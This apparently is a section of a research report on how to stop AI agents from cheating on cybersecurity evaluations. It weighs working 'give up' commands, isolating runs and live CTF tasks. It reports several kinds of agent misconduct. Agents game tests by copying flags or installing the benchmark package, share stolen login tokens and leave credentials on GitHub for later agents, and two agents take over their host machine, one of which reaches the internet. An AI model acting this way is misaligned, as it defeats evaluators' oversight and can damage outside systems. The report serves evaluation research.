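Evaluators can keep such tasks and give the model a way to report that it is stuck. In Anthropic's reruns, its internal research model always used a command for abandoning a broken task when it had one. Adding such a command takes little effort, but the command has to work, as the early Opus 4.6 shows. The evidence comes from one model in one situation, and a model that expects a reward only for passing may not use the command.

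Checking that tasks were solvable would not have prevented cheating by o3, which cheated on tasks where honest progress was possible, or by the models that looked up answers on Cybench.

### Keeping runs apart

The July attack is the main evidence for isolating runs from one another. OpenAI's agents used the shared package server to reach milestones that, according to Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra, they could not have reached working alone. With separate servers, an agent that found 14 login tokens could not have passed them to hundreds of others so easily.

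Isolation also protects scores from cooperation that looks harmless. In the message board's first hours, agents mostly used it to help one another find valid solutions to their tasks. A pass earned that way involves a real attack on the target, but it does not measure what one agent can do alone.

Separate servers would not have kept every agent inside the sandbox. According to OpenAI, on 9 July two agents independently took control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox, and the second then got past the network controls and reached the internet. Separate servers would probably have made the attack smaller and slower, but might not have prevented it.

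Isolating agents from one another costs more as the number of runs grows, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Isolation inside the sandbox is also of limited use when agents can reach the internet. In AISI's July runs, one agent left messages and account details on GitHub, where later agents found them. Isolation would also have made no difference to o1-preview, which acted alone.

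### Fresh competition tasks

Lee and colleagues avoid the problem of published answers by entering agents in live CTF competitions, where no walkthroughs exist yet. The agents compete as one team, and a program between them and the competition passes on only the first correct flag for each task and keeps a separate record for each agent. This way, one agent's success doesn't distort the scoreboard or spoil the task for the others.

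With a web search tool, an agent's success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, but the logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63 of these, the agent copied the flag from an outside source. In one case it installed the benchmark's software package, which included every flag. The higher rate amounts to about 62 extra solutions across 540 combinations of model and task, so cheating could account for the whole gain.

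Without web search, three models solved an average of 6.3% of the live tasks and 14.4% of the older ones. The models may have reproduced some older solutions from their training data, but the live tasks may also have been harder, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. When they told two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the older tasks, the success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. That drop could be due to chance, and the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge.

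The three models ranked in the same order on both sets of tasks, so an old benchmark may still be useful for comparing models even when its scores are too high. However, three models would rank in the same order by chance one time in six.

Live competitions are hard to use for measurement. They are short, so Lee and colleagues could not repeat their runs often enough to calculate margins of error. Scores from different competitions are hard to compare, and tasks stop being fresh once competitors publish their solutions. Outside evaluators also have no official solutions to run beforehand, so they cannot check that the tasks work.

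Fresh tasks would have prevented models from looking up answers on Cybench, but they don't protect the test infrastructure. If the tasks come from a live competition, a model that goes out of scope could even do more harm, because it might attack servers belonging to organisers who never agreed to host a safety test.
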